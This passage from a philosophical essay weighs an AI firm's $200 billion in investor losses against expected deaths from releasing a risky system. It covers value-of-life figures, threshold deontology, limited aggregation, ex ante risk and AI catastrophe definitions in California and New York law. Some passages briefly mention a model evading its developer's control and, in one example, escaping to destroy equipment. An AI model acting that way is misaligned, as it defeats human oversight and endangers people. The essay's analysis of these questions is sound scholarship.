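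Suppose the delay put 50,000 people out of work and affected them all as severely as the Pennsylvanian men. They would lose between 50,000 and 75,000 years of life. If each victim of the disaster would otherwise have lived another 40 years, 1,000 expected deaths amount to 40,000 lost years. On these numbers the job losses alone would outweigh the expected deaths, though by far less than a threshold requires. But the Pennsylvanian men lost their jobs in a declining industrial region, and many never earned as much again. Most people who leave an AI firm will find work sooner. The firm could also keep paying them through the year. That would prevent much of the harm if it comes from losing income, but less if it comes from losing the work itself.

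Extending the Pennsylvanian results to a whole economy would be a mistake. In *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (2024), Amy Finkelstein and three other economists compared parts of the United States that the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 hit harder with parts it hit less hard. For each percentage-point rise in unemployment, the death rate fell by about half a per cent, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Cleaner air from reduced economic activity explained more than a third of the fall.

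The two studies are compatible, because losing a job can shorten a worker's life while the recession that caused the layoff lengthens the lives of his neighbours, who breathe less exhaust. Together they undermine the rule that a fixed amount of lost income means one more death. A general recession changes pollution, traffic and working hours as well as incomes, while a delay at a single firm would do little to clean the air. The lower mortality during the Great Recession is therefore a poor reason to expect the delay to save lives, but it does cast doubt on reading the table's $10 trillion row as a forecast of 92,200 deaths.

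### Why the value of a statistical life fails for catastrophes

The VSL is sound when used as economists intended. According to Viscusi and Aldy, government should value the reduction in people's risk of death, not the lives that turn out to have been saved. In a memo that gives the example of paying $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the US Coast Guard tells government economists not to use quantified costs and benefits as the sole basis for deciding which regulations are justified. The firm would be relying on them alone if it released the system because $200 billion is more than $14.2 billion.

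These payments don't scale up to large risks. Multiplying $132 by 50,000 suggests that a person would pay $6.6 million to avoid a 1 in 2 chance of death, but hardly anybody has $6.6 million. There may also be no sum she would accept to face that chance. This is less of a problem in the delay case, because each person's added risk is only 1 in 8 million. The problem in that case is that the deaths would all happen together.

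*Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and would each pay $900 to eliminate it. In the extinction case every person also faces a 1 in 10,000 risk, so both cases involve one expected death for every 10,000 people. But in the economists' usual setting, someone who names a price for her own small risk assumes that her family, town and country will carry on if she dies. Her price therefore leaves out most of what is terrible about everyone dying at once.

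In the extinction case, at a VSL of $14.2 million, avoiding a 1 in 10,000 risk is worth $1,420 to each investor, while release would bring each of them $2,000. An investor who thought only about her own money and survival would therefore vote to risk human extinction. If that seems absurd, it is largely because almost nobody thinks about extinction that way. One could try to repair the VSL by raising it for mass deaths. If each death in a disaster counted three times over, the highest multiplier that permitted release in the original delay case would fall from about 14 to under 5. But nobody knows the correct adjustment, and it can't be inferred from the usual evidence, which comes largely from the extra wages people receive for dangerous jobs.

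The VSL also depends on what people can afford. The Department of Transportation's figure rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 because it is adjusted for prices and real incomes, but the constraint against killing people did not become 56 per cent stronger over that period. Using the American figure for the whole world, as the calculations above do, at least treats everyone's death alike. Poor people can pay far less to avoid a risk, and a firm that used their own willingness to pay might put the figure at $2 million. The investors' $200 billion would then equal 100,000 lives, enough to meet Nagel's threshold twice over. The poorer the people in danger, the easier it would be to justify endangering them. That may be tolerable when a government decides how to spend a poor country's own safety budget, but it is a perverse way to decide what outsiders may do to its citizens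 for profit.

### Straight lines and separate cases

Wonnell doubts that a single formula could capture how people judge these cases. He suggests that killing ten innocent people might be justified only if it saved ten thousand lives, a ratio of 1,000 to one. He then imagines that the only way to save the human race, which he puts at 7 billion people, is to use an atomic bomb that would kill 10 million innocent people. That ratio is only 700 to one, so the same rule would forbid using the bomb, even though everyone would then die, including the 10 million. Wonnell concludes that the two questions seem morally separate and that no linear rule can settle both.

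Wonnell is right about a rule that only multiplies the number killed, but a rule that also adds a fixed amount can fit both judgements. Suppose the number saved must be at least 4,000 plus 600 times the number killed. Killing ten people then requires saving 10,000, and killing 10 million requires saving just over 6 billion, which using the bomb would do. However, someone who combined two dangerous projects into one would need to meet the fixed amount only once, so two acts that were each impermissible could become permissible together. Wonnell could also reply that a rule can fit two judgements without explaining them. Perhaps the bomb is justified because the victims would die anyway, or because humanity would otherwise end, and neither reason has much to do with ratios.

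Anyone who wants a formula in which lives always come before money also faces a mathematical obstacle. If deaths come only in whole numbers, a single numerical score can put lives first by counting all the money in the world as less than one death. But expected deaths can take any value, such as 0.3 or 0.30001, which leaves no gaps between values for the money to fit into. No single score can therefore rank every pair of options by expected deaths first and money second. Someone who believes in strict priority needs two separate scores, with the consequences for tiny risks shown by Martin Smith's example of the drive to the pharmacy.

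### The charge of arbitrariness

Even a formula that matched everyone's intuitions would be open to Alexander's complaint that nothing justifies drawing the line in one place rather than another. The philosopher Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, turned this complaint into a formal problem. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. Murdering one person to save one is wrong, and a moderate deontologist will say that murdering one to save 400 is permissible. Ellis argues that such a person seems committed to four claims that cannot all be true:

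1. At some number of hostages, the murder stops being wrong.
2. Nobody can specify that number without being arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Some people reply that a wise person can judge where the number lies without a formula. Ellis calls this little more than bluff, because judgement needs some basis, and the wrongness of murder and the badness of its alternatives seem to share no common measure. He contrasts this with breaking a speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about how fast is too fast, but they at least know which considerations matter, because speed limits exist to prevent death and injury and the driver is trying to save a life.

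Ellis was writing about lives on both sides, and his contrast suggests that money makes the problem worse. A defender of thresholds who counts only lives has to say how many deaths must be averted to outweigh the wrong of causing one. One who also counts money has to choose a weight for dollars, with even less to guide the choice. Money also comes in smaller steps. Each additional hostage is another person who would die, so it is just about believable that one more could make a difference, but it is hard to believe that one more dollar could. With a multiplier of 10 and money at full weight, a firm that would lose exactly $142 billion by waiting must wait, while a firm that would lose a dollar more may expose the world to 1,000 expected deaths.

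The obvious response is that the threshold is vague. Nobody can say which hair a man must lose to become bald, but some men are bald and others are not. Similarly, there may be a range of losses for which it is indeterminate whether the firm may release its system, with clear cases on either side. If so, no single dollar makes the release permissible, but this does not answer Ellis's question of why the range lies around $142 billion rather than $142 trillion.

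In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, a chapter in Hurd's collection of essays on Alexander, Moore answers that critics have misunderstood what happens below the threshold. On his view, the more stringent obligation always prevails, and the threshold is the point at which the obligation to prevent the disaster becomes more stringent than the obligation not to kill. The threshold therefore doesn't have to be added to the theory separately. Moore accepts that this reply needs an independent account of stringency, since otherwise "more stringent" just means "prevails". The investors' defenders must also show that sparing comfortable people a $2,000 loss is an obligation at all, and that it keeps growing more stringent as the number of investors rises.

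Alexander also objects that once the threshold is reached, the theory treats the people it sacrifices as "expendable resources". Johnson (2019) denies this in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, because she thinks the constraint still applies even when infringing it is permissible. She compares a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars with a man who can save 10,001 only by killing a bystander to reach a bomb's detonator. Each saves a net 10,000 lives. The entrepreneur can be proud and cheerful about it, but anyone would worry about the man if he felt the same. He should feel what Johnson, following the philosopher Stephen de Wijze, calls *tragic-remorse*, which combines guilt about what he did to the victim with the knowledge that he had to do it. He may also owe reparations.

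The firm could not compensate the victims' families, because the entire $200 billion, divided among 10 million victims, would come to only $20,000 for each family. Johnson's explanation of why thresholds exist gives the investors little support either. She thinks respect for the dignity of persons requires an agent to take account of everyone her actions and omissions affect, including those who will die if she does nothing. That might extend to savers, since the delay affects them too. But it is harder to see how having $2,000 less in a healthy savings account offends a person's dignity than to see how being left to die does.

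Wonnell's last worry is that moderate deontology is open to political abuse, because people have so much freedom in deciding which acts a constraint covers and when it gives way. In the delay case, a firm that began with a multiplier of 20 and full weight for money would have to wait. Its managers could permit release by cutting the multiplier to 14, by using the Department's 2019 VSL of $10.9 million and cutting the multiplier only to 18, or by lowering their estimate of the danger by a third. Each change would look like a technical correction. Zamir and Medina (2011), in a response to critiques of *Law, Economics, and Morality*, still defend formalisation as a way to make the analysis of constraints more rigorous. With a formula, the firm has to write down its assumptions, but this protects the public very little if the same managers choose the numbers after learning how much a delay would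 cost.

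## Whether many small losses add up to a death

In the delay case, a hundred million people lose $2,000 each, and the formula treats these losses as a single loss of $200 billion. Comparing that total with the expected deaths requires *aggregation*, which means adding up different people's losses and comparing the totals. Someone who thinks money counts may still deny that small losses to a very large number of people can justify a firm in endangering a person.

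### Norcross's chain

*Full aggregation* is the view that enough small losses can outweigh any large one. Norcross defended it in *Comparing Harms* through a series of small steps. Most people would agree that a great many people losing both arms is worse than one death. A much larger number of broken legs is worse still, and so on through sprains and migraines to mild headaches. If every step is right and "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then some finite number of headaches is worse than a death.

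A similar chain can end in money. Suppose that 1,000 people losing both arms is worse than one death, that a million broken legs is worse than that, and that ten people losing $2,000 each is worse than one broken leg. Then 10 million losses of $2,000, or $20 billion, are worse than one death. On these assumptions, the investors' $200 billion, or 100 million losses of $2,000, outweighs ten deaths. The chain also shows that enough such losses would outweigh 1,000 deaths, but not that 100 million would be enough.

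That argument's conclusion is also about which outcome is worse, while a threshold is about what someone may do. In *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, Kelleher (2014) grants for the sake of argument that enough headaches are worse than a death, and defends people who still deny that anyone may let a person die to cure the headaches.

Norcross argues that this position leads to strange choices. A rescuer can save one life, save 1,000 people from losing both arms, or save a million people from breaking a leg. If the arms outweigh the life and the legs outweigh the arms, but no number of broken legs can outweigh a life, then each option is outweighed by one of the others. If she may choose any of them, she may set off to save the life. But if a tree then blocks the road to the million people, she has to turn round and save the 1,000, even though she was never going to help the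 million.

Kelleher replies with an example about a Scrabble tournament. Anne has always beaten Bill, Bill has always beaten Clara, and Clara has always beaten Anne. Someone who has promised to bet on a final between all three may sensibly pick Anne. If the organisers disqualify Bill, the bettor must switch to Clara, even though he never intended to bet on Bill. The example shows that losing an unwanted option can change what a person ought to choose, but not that choices between lives and headaches work this way.

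### The man in the transmitter room

The best-known case against full aggregation comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In it, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him requires turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

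Scanlon's explanation rests on his moral theory, *contractualism*, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualism requires objections to a principle to come from individuals. Each viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football, and Jones can object to an hour of agony. Nobody experiences the sum of the viewers' disappointments, so nobody can raise it as an objection.

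Simons (2008), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*, considers a version of the case in which the faulty equipment would injure nobody but would do $1 million of damage to a neighbour's property unless the station interrupted the match. Simons suggests that the station may keep broadcasting to its billion viewers, provided it pays for the damage. Many small pleasures can apparently together outweigh a property loss, even if they cannot outweigh a man's agony. Similarly, the savers' $2,000 losses might together outweigh other financial losses but not deaths.

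Judith Jarvis Thomson applied a similar idea to rights in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She held that it is permissible to infringe a right only if respecting it would be sufficiently worse for some individual than infringing it would be for the person who holds it. On her view, the losses of different people cannot be added together to meet this condition. So it may be permissible to take someone's car without asking to drive a dying man to hospital, but not to get a thousand people home a minute earlier.

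If the disaster happened, each saver's loss would be far smaller than a victim's, so Thomson's principle would exclude the $200 billion however many savers there were. But the principle seems to exclude too much. If killing one person would save a million, none of the million would lose more by dying than the victim would, so the principle would still forbid the killing. Threshold deontologists want to add up lives, so they cannot adopt the principle as it stands and need a reason to add up deaths but not $2,000 losses.

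### Limited aggregation

*Limited aggregation* is the view that losses to many people may be added up against one person's loss only if each is serious enough compared with that person's. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) introduces the view by noting that many people would let one person die to save a large enough number from paralysis, but not to cure mild headaches, however many. Scanlon explains this by saying that paralysis is "relevant" to death and a headache is not. He does not say exactly where relevance ends, but other philosophers have tried to.

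Kamm holds that some losses are too small to consider when other people have much more at stake, and that considering them would be disrespectful. In her view, a loss must be very severe to count against a death. According to Tomlin, she thinks it would be disrespectful to help people facing paraplegia instead of someone who will die, but not disrespectful to help people facing quadriplegia instead. She does not even let trivial losses break a tie. If a rescuer can either save Albert or save Betty and cure Collin's sore throat, Kamm thinks Albert should not lose his chance because of the sore throat.

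Alex Voorhoeve calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims. On this view, a person's claim to help is stronger the more she would benefit and the worse off she would otherwise be, but it counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. To test this, Voorhoeve asks whether she could permissibly put her own claim first. If she would be wrong to save her own finger rather than a stranger's life, then no number of fingers can outweigh a life. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, develops the idea by asking whether others could sympathise with someone who put her own claim first.

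Both tests compare one claim with another. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, instead propose a fixed threshold, which is separate from the threshold for overriding a constraint. It depends on what human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as friendship, knowledge and creative work. These needs include food, water, and the ability to think and move about. Claims to keep any of these are above the threshold, so they can be added together and weighed against any other claim, including a claim to avoid death. Claims below the threshold, such as a claim to avoid liver spots, never count against claims above it.

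These philosophers' tests suggest how they might treat three kinds of economic loss, though none of them discusses shares or layoffs in the works described here.

| Loss | Kamm | Voorhoeve | Liao and Lim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 from a comfortable saver's portfolio | Too small to count against a death | Probably too small | Below the threshold |
| A lost job | Too small, if paraplegia is | Depends on how long and how severe the hardship is | Above only if the worker loses something like food or shelter |
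| Personal bankruptcy | Too small, unless it ruins a life as completely as quadriplegia | Probably counts if it brings years of severe hardship | Above if it leaves her destitute, below if she keeps a home and an income |

Voorhoeve's test is harder to apply to the portfolio than it looks. Most people think someone must give up $2,000 if doing so would save a drowning stranger, yet many of them also think she may keep the money when a charity could use it to help save a life. If she may, losing $2,000 seems relevant after all when weighed against a stranger's life. One reply is that charities could go on asking until she had nothing left, whereas the drowning man needs help once. A more direct reply is that the firm would be endangering people, so the test should be whether a saver could permissibly endanger a stranger to keep her $2,000. She plainly could not if the stranger would then die,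 but the answer is less clear if the danger is tiny.

Under Liao and Lim's threshold, the firm's workers have a stronger case than its investors. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 workers who lost their jobs became destitute. Their claims would be above the threshold, so they could be added together and weighed against the deaths. But a ten-to-one threshold requires averting 10,000 deaths to justify 1,000 expected deaths, so 5,000 claims would be too few even if each counted as much as a death.

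Liao and Lim also consider a choice between saving one person's limb and giving $1 million each to a million well-off people, who would spend it on luxuries. The gifts total $1 trillion, five times the investors' loss. Liao and Lim accept that saving the limb takes priority. They defend this by saying that nobody is morally required to give people money for luxuries. That is true, but their view implies that one must save the limb, so they also need to show that giving out the money instead would be wrong.

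These theories mainly concern whom to help, while the firm needs to justify putting people in danger, so passing a test of relevance would not be enough. But if no number of $2,000 losses could justify leaving one person to die, it is hard to see how such losses could justify causing a death.

Looking at a single decision may also understate what caution costs investors. Tomlin notes that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments is relevant when weighed against a death, even if a single one may not be. A saver who lost $2,000 to a delay every year for forty years would lose $80,000, which could be most of her retirement savings. But a policy of releasing each time would endanger the public forty times, so there would also be more danger to justify.

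### Tomlin's and Horton's objections

Tomlin accepted a comparative form of limited aggregation but gave it up because of how it handles groups whose members have different claims. A defender of the view has to say which claim sets the standard that the others must meet.

Suppose a claim counts only if it is relevant to the strongest claim on either side. In a case adapted from one of Tomlin's examples, releasing a product would ruin some workers, and waiting would cost a vast number of savers $2,000 each. Suppose the savers' losses are relevant to the workers' ruin and outweigh it, so the firm should release. The firm then learns that waiting would also kill one person, which ought to strengthen the case for release. But the savers' losses are not relevant to a death, so they no longer count. If enough workers face ruin, their claims outweigh the single death, and the firm now has to wait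 because it learned that waiting would kill someone.

An alternative is to compare each claim only with the claims on the other side. Suppose a rescuer can save one person from death or ten people from severe impairment, and the ten only just outweigh the one. Now add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The one added person's claim counts because it is compared with severe impairments, while the billion claims don't count because they are compared with a death. Adding him can therefore mean that the rescuer should save the dying person's side, despite the billion people facing the same impairment on the other. Tomlin tries two further rules and finds that both can make a group less worth saving when someone who needs help joins it.

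Liao and Lim have a good answer to this. They hold that a claim's relevance depends on the claim itself and not on competing claims, so it cannot become irrelevant when someone in greater danger appears. The drawback is that two very similar losses can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In their example, a one-inch cut might be just deep enough to affect basic health while a 0.9-inch cut is not. One person with a one-inch cut would then take priority over any number of people with 0.9-inch cuts. Liao and Lim reply that the cuts differ in kind, since only the one-inch cut affects how the body functions, and that the boundary may be blurred anyway. The second reply is better for money, because a family that can just afford food may be only a few dollars better off than one that cannot.

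Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) raises a different problem, which Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) illustrates with hospital wards. Suppose lost limbs are relevant to a death but lost fingers are not, and both are relevant to paraplegia. Five people about to lose a limb outweigh one dying man, and 1,000 people about to lose a finger outweigh 100 facing paraplegia. The hospital then merges the wards, putting the dying man and the 100 in one and those about to lose limbs or fingers in the other. If the second ward outweighs the first, the result is absurd, because the dying man alone would outweigh the 1,000 people losing fingers, yet his side would lose once 100 cases of paraplegia were added to it and five lost limbs to theirs. If the first ward outweighs the second, the dying man and the 100 win together even though each lost separately.

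Hart thinks limited aggregationists should accept that the first ward wins. This result is odd, but he points out that combinations often differ in value from their parts. One bookend is little use without the other, and a football team can beat opponents who are better in every position because its players work well together. He also argues that every form of limited aggregation has this feature, since pairing the same four groups differently reverses the winners. Liao and Lim's version seems to be an exception. If a lost finger fell below their threshold, it would be irrelevant to paraplegia as well as to death, and the 1,000 would never have won.

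So these objections do not refute limited aggregation, but they favour a fixed standard of seriousness over a purely comparative one. A fixed standard is also less favourable to the investors, because they cannot make $2,000 count by comparing it with a weaker claim.

Tomlin doubts that even a sound theory of competing claims would apply to most hospital budgets, because a hospital can usually treat some patients of each kind. The firm cannot both release the system and wait, but it may be able to release it to a few users or wait six months. If so, Tomlin's doubt would apply to the firm too.

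### Risks before, deaths after

So far we have compared a saver who loses $2,000 with a person who dies. But when the firm decides, nobody knows whether anyone will die. We can judge a person's complaint *ex ante*, by the risk she faces beforehand, or *ex post*, by what happens to her.

Suppose the 10 million people the disaster would kill all live in one city. Each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. If a statistical life is valued at $14 million, avoiding that risk is worth $1,400 to each resident, while waiting costs each saver $2,000. Ex ante, a saver has a slightly stronger complaint than a resident, and the two complaints are close enough to compare. Ex post, if the disaster happens, a resident has lost her life and a saver would have lost only $2,000, and no version of limited aggregation allows adding up the savers' losses to outweigh her death.

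In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante standpoint with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Every parent thinking only of her own child would choose the second. If the doctors choose it, about 1,000 children will die, and ex post each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have had. Frick thinks it matters more that the choice was in every child's interests when the doctors made it.

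Aaron James has also defended the ex ante standpoint. Part of its appeal is that air travel and construction will certainly kill somebody over the years, and if that person's death were enough to rule out the practice, hardly any useful activity would be permissible.

The case for the ex post standpoint is that not knowing who will die does not make the death less serious. In Simons's example, a television station can keep a World Cup match on the air only by sending a signal that will make one viewer's television explode, probably killing him. Each of a billion viewers faces about a one-in-a-billion risk, worth 1.4 cents at a VSL of $14 million, and most would happily accept that risk to see the match. Simons still thinks sending the signal hardly seems permissible. The viewers all benefit, so the problem cannot be that some people gain at others' expense.

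Kelleher rejects the ex post standpoint because of a case in which Alice has a 99 per cent chance of dying and someone else has a headache. If a doctor cures the headache and Alice happens to survive, the ex post view implies that she never had a claim to the doctor's help, which seems wrong. In the delay case, the view likewise implies that if the firm released the system and nothing went wrong, the people it had endangered would have no complaint.

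But Kelleher also describes a case that poses a problem for the ex ante view. On an island of 300,000,001 people, one is dying of a disease. A visitor has enough medicine either to cure her or to cut everyone else's risk of dying from the disease by 1 in 10 million. The second option would prevent 30 expected deaths, and Kelleher thinks the visitor may choose it and perhaps should. Yet each healthy person has only a tiny claim, which Kelleher supposes is no stronger than a claim to have a headache cured. If tiny claims may add up to outweigh a life here, it is hard to see why claims to have headaches cured may not do the same.

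Kelleher proposes that, at least in cases of giving aid, we look at the kind of good an act does instead of comparing individuals' claims. Reducing the islanders' risks prevents deaths, which is relevant when the alternative is saving a life. Curing headaches isn't, however many are cured, because it prevents only headaches. Kelleher leaves open whether this also applies to harming people. If it does, the firm's release would count as risking deaths to save money, and the savers could not make their losses relevant by pointing out how small each person's risk was.

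Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that limited aggregation has unacceptable implications when people make risky choices repeatedly. Suppose it is permissible to impose a 1 in 10 million risk of death on a stranger to spare someone else a migraine. If people do this 10 million times, they should expect to prevent 10 million migraines and cause one death. Limited aggregation would forbid that trade in a single choice. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without risk, and blames assumptions about how choices made at different times must fit together. He thinks we have independent reasons to reject those assumptions. Even if he is right, a firm that plans a long series of releases has no good reason to assess only the next one.

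### Spreading the danger

Simons distinguishes *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person will be harmed, from *population risk*, the number of people likely to be harmed. He imagines an ambulance that has to speed down one of two roads to save two patients. One road has two pedestrians, each with a 50 per cent chance of being killed, and the other has twelve, each with a 10 per cent chance. The second road has the higher expected death toll, 1.2 against 1.0, but Simons prefers it because it puts nobody in such extreme danger.

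He doubts that the distinction often matters when the risks are small, because people usually benefit enough from such activities to make up for the risks. The delay case is an exception, because most of the people in danger would receive nothing from the release. Simons rejects the reply that this evens out over a lifetime because everyone imposes risks on others and benefits from risky activities. He thinks that reasoning could excuse almost any unfair distribution of risk as long as society as a whole gained.

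The ex ante comparison also depends heavily on where the danger falls.

| Whom the disaster could kill | Risk to each person | Value of avoiding it | Value for everyone at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people in one city | 1 in 10,000 | $1,400 | $14 billion |
| 10 million people, at random, worldwide | 1 in 8 million | $1.75 | $14 billion |
| All 8 billion people | 1 in 10,000 | $1,400 | $11.2 trillion |

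The first two rows both have 1,000 expected deaths. But when the danger is worldwide, each person's complaint shrinks from $1,400 to $1.75, while each saver's stays at $2,000. On a comparative version of limited aggregation, the endangered people's claims might then be too weak to count against the savers', so the firm could ignore all 8 billion of them. The firm would also have a reason not to find out where a disaster would strike, because learning that it would hit one particular city would make the residents' complaints 800 times stronger. This is a serious objection to relying on individual risk alone.

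A disaster that killed everyone would be an even harder case for the view. Nobody's individual complaint would be stronger than a city resident's, although the expected deaths would be 800 times as many. Adding up the complaints would account for the difference, but contractualists like Scanlon want to avoid that kind of addition.

Even adding up everyone's risks leaves out whether people would die separately or all together. Suppose one product gives each of 8 billion people an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them all. The first will almost certainly kill about 800,000 people, while the second will probably kill nobody but might end humanity. Each person's own risk is the same in both cases, so an ex ante view based only on those risks cannot distinguish them. It also seems wrong to say that the risk of extinction will even out over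 a lifetime of other risks, because nobody would receive any benefits after extinction.

Efforts to prevent catastrophes raise a related problem. A *Summary* of Emma Curran's work on longtermism and catastrophic risk describes a donor who can either save ten people from near-certain death or fund safety research that slightly reduces the risk AI poses to 100 million people. Each of the 100 million faces a risk of about one in a million. Ex ante views that limit or reject aggregation favour the ten, and would still do so if more people faced the risk. This reasoning makes it hard to justify spending much to remove a small risk to everybody, just as it makes it easy to justify imposing one.

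The ex post standpoint also has trouble with these cases. If a possible death always ruled out the savers' losses, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster would do so, which is the same problem lexical priority faced. If its defenders discount each possible victim's complaint by the chance that the disaster happens, they return to the ex ante figures. They need to discount for probability without treating a small chance of death like a small financial loss, perhaps by adding up expected deaths separately, as Kelleher's proposal suggests.

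### When the savers' losses count

Whether the $200 billion counts therefore depends on how we add up losses and when we judge them, two questions that philosophers usually discuss separately.

| How losses add up | Judged by risk beforehand | Judged by the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | The $2,000 losses count | The $2,000 losses count |
| Limited aggregation | They can count, because $2,000 is comparable with $1,400 | They do not count against deaths, though destitution might |
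| Thomson's principle | They count one at a time, and only if each is sufficiently larger than the risk to each person | They do not count |

With a ten-to-one threshold and money at full weight, full aggregation would permit release in the delay case, as the formula did. If the danger fell on one city, limited aggregation applied ex ante would also permit release, but Thomson's principle would probably forbid it, because the saver's $2,000 loss is not much more than the $1,400 value of each resident's risk. If the same danger were spread across the world, the saver's loss would be more than 1,000 times the value of each person's risk, and Thomson's principle could permit release without adding up losses.

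Limited aggregationists who want to count the savers' losses must therefore defend the ex ante standpoint in a case unlike those that make it attractive. In Frick's example, every parent would choose the risky vaccine for her own child. But in the delay case, a city resident who owned no shares would not choose the release for herself, because it would give her a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and nothing in return. Even if she agreed that her risk is worth only $1,400, she could ask why she should bear it so that someone else can have $2,000.

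## How laws and company safety rules set money beside deaths

People who write safety rules have to specify figures, even though philosophers can leave open whether money and deaths belong on one scale. Several recent definitions of an AI catastrophe list a sum of money alongside a number of casualties. Courts have been deciding for much longer whether officials may consider the cost of safety, and their answers vary by statute.

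### Definitions of an AI catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 to make developers of the most powerful AI models publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

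New York has adopted the same test. The governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, explains that the amendment replaced the act's original description of harm with California's. Congress may still override such state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a pending bill that would bar new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting, though one of the bill's sponsors now wants to keep more protective state laws.

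OpenAI works with two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with such laws, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September it was still applying the policy to its model Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed at the highest level of hacking ability.

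Dividing the money by the casualties gives a ratio for each definition. The table includes an earlier version of SB 53 from an analysis for the California State Assembly.

| Definition | Casualties | Money | Dollars per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
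| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | $20 million |
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Roughly $100 million |

The last ratio is based on reading "thousands" as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion. With 9,000 casualties and the same $200 billion, it would fall to about $22 million per casualty. With 2,000 casualties and $900 billion, it would rise to $450 million.

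Either the casualties or the financial damage in a definition is enough to trigger the same duties, but that does not make the two equally bad. A school may close for 30 centimetres of snow or for a temperature of −25°C without judging the two equally severe. These ratios are therefore not exchange rates. If they were, the investors' $200 billion in the delay case would equal 10,000 casualties under the state laws and 2,000 under the Preparedness Framework. Between drafts, California's legislators halved the number of casualties and kept the $1 billion figure. This doubled the dollars per casualty, but the legislators had probably not come to think people twice as valuable.

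An exchange rate would also allow the two kinds of harm to be added together. At $20 million a casualty, 45 deaths and $950 million of damage come to $1.85 billion, but an incident with those results would meet neither half of California's test. An incident that caused 51 serious injuries and no damage would meet the casualty half. The test also treats a serious injury like a death, whereas regulators who assign money values to both value most injuries at far less than a death.

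The definitions suggest that their drafters thought a purely financial disaster could be grave enough to call a catastrophe. But they cover money that an AI system destroys, which is a harm of releasing the system, whereas the investors' case depends on their money counting as a reason to release it.

### Property destroyed and profit forgone

Neither state law counts the investors' $200 billion. Both include intangible property, so the theft of trade secrets could count. However, the loss has to arise from an incident involving a model, and a firm that delays its model has caused no incident. A profit that nobody has earned is also nobody's property. The earlier Californian wording, "rights in money or property", would exclude the profit too, although it looks broader, because investors have no right to that profit. Eberle's test excludes it for the same reason.

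The laws go further and disregard share prices. AGORA's text of SB 53 and the amending bill in the New York State Legislature both exclude losses in equity value from property damage. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $600 million of equipment without hurting anyone, and the developer's shares fall by $200 billion. Only the $600 million counts, so the laws do not class the incident as a catastrophe.

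Neither text gives a reason for excluding shareholders' losses, so the exclusion doesn't show that legislators thought those losses morally unimportant. They may have left them out because a large company's value can move by billions of dollars on an ordinary day, or because a share price falls partly due to property damage, which the law already counts. SB 53 also treats property damage differently depending on the purpose of the provision. Under its reporting rules, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, whereas property damage is enough under its whistleblower protections.

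The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm refers to "economic damage" instead of property and has no exception for shares. OpenAI uses the definition to identify dangerous capabilities, and requires a plausible path from the capability to the harm and an outcome that nobody could bring about without frontier AI. A $200 billion loss caused by the system would therefore be a severe harm. The definition would not cover the same loss from a delay, although the phrase "economic damage" could if taken alone, because investors can lose money from a delay without any such capability being involved.

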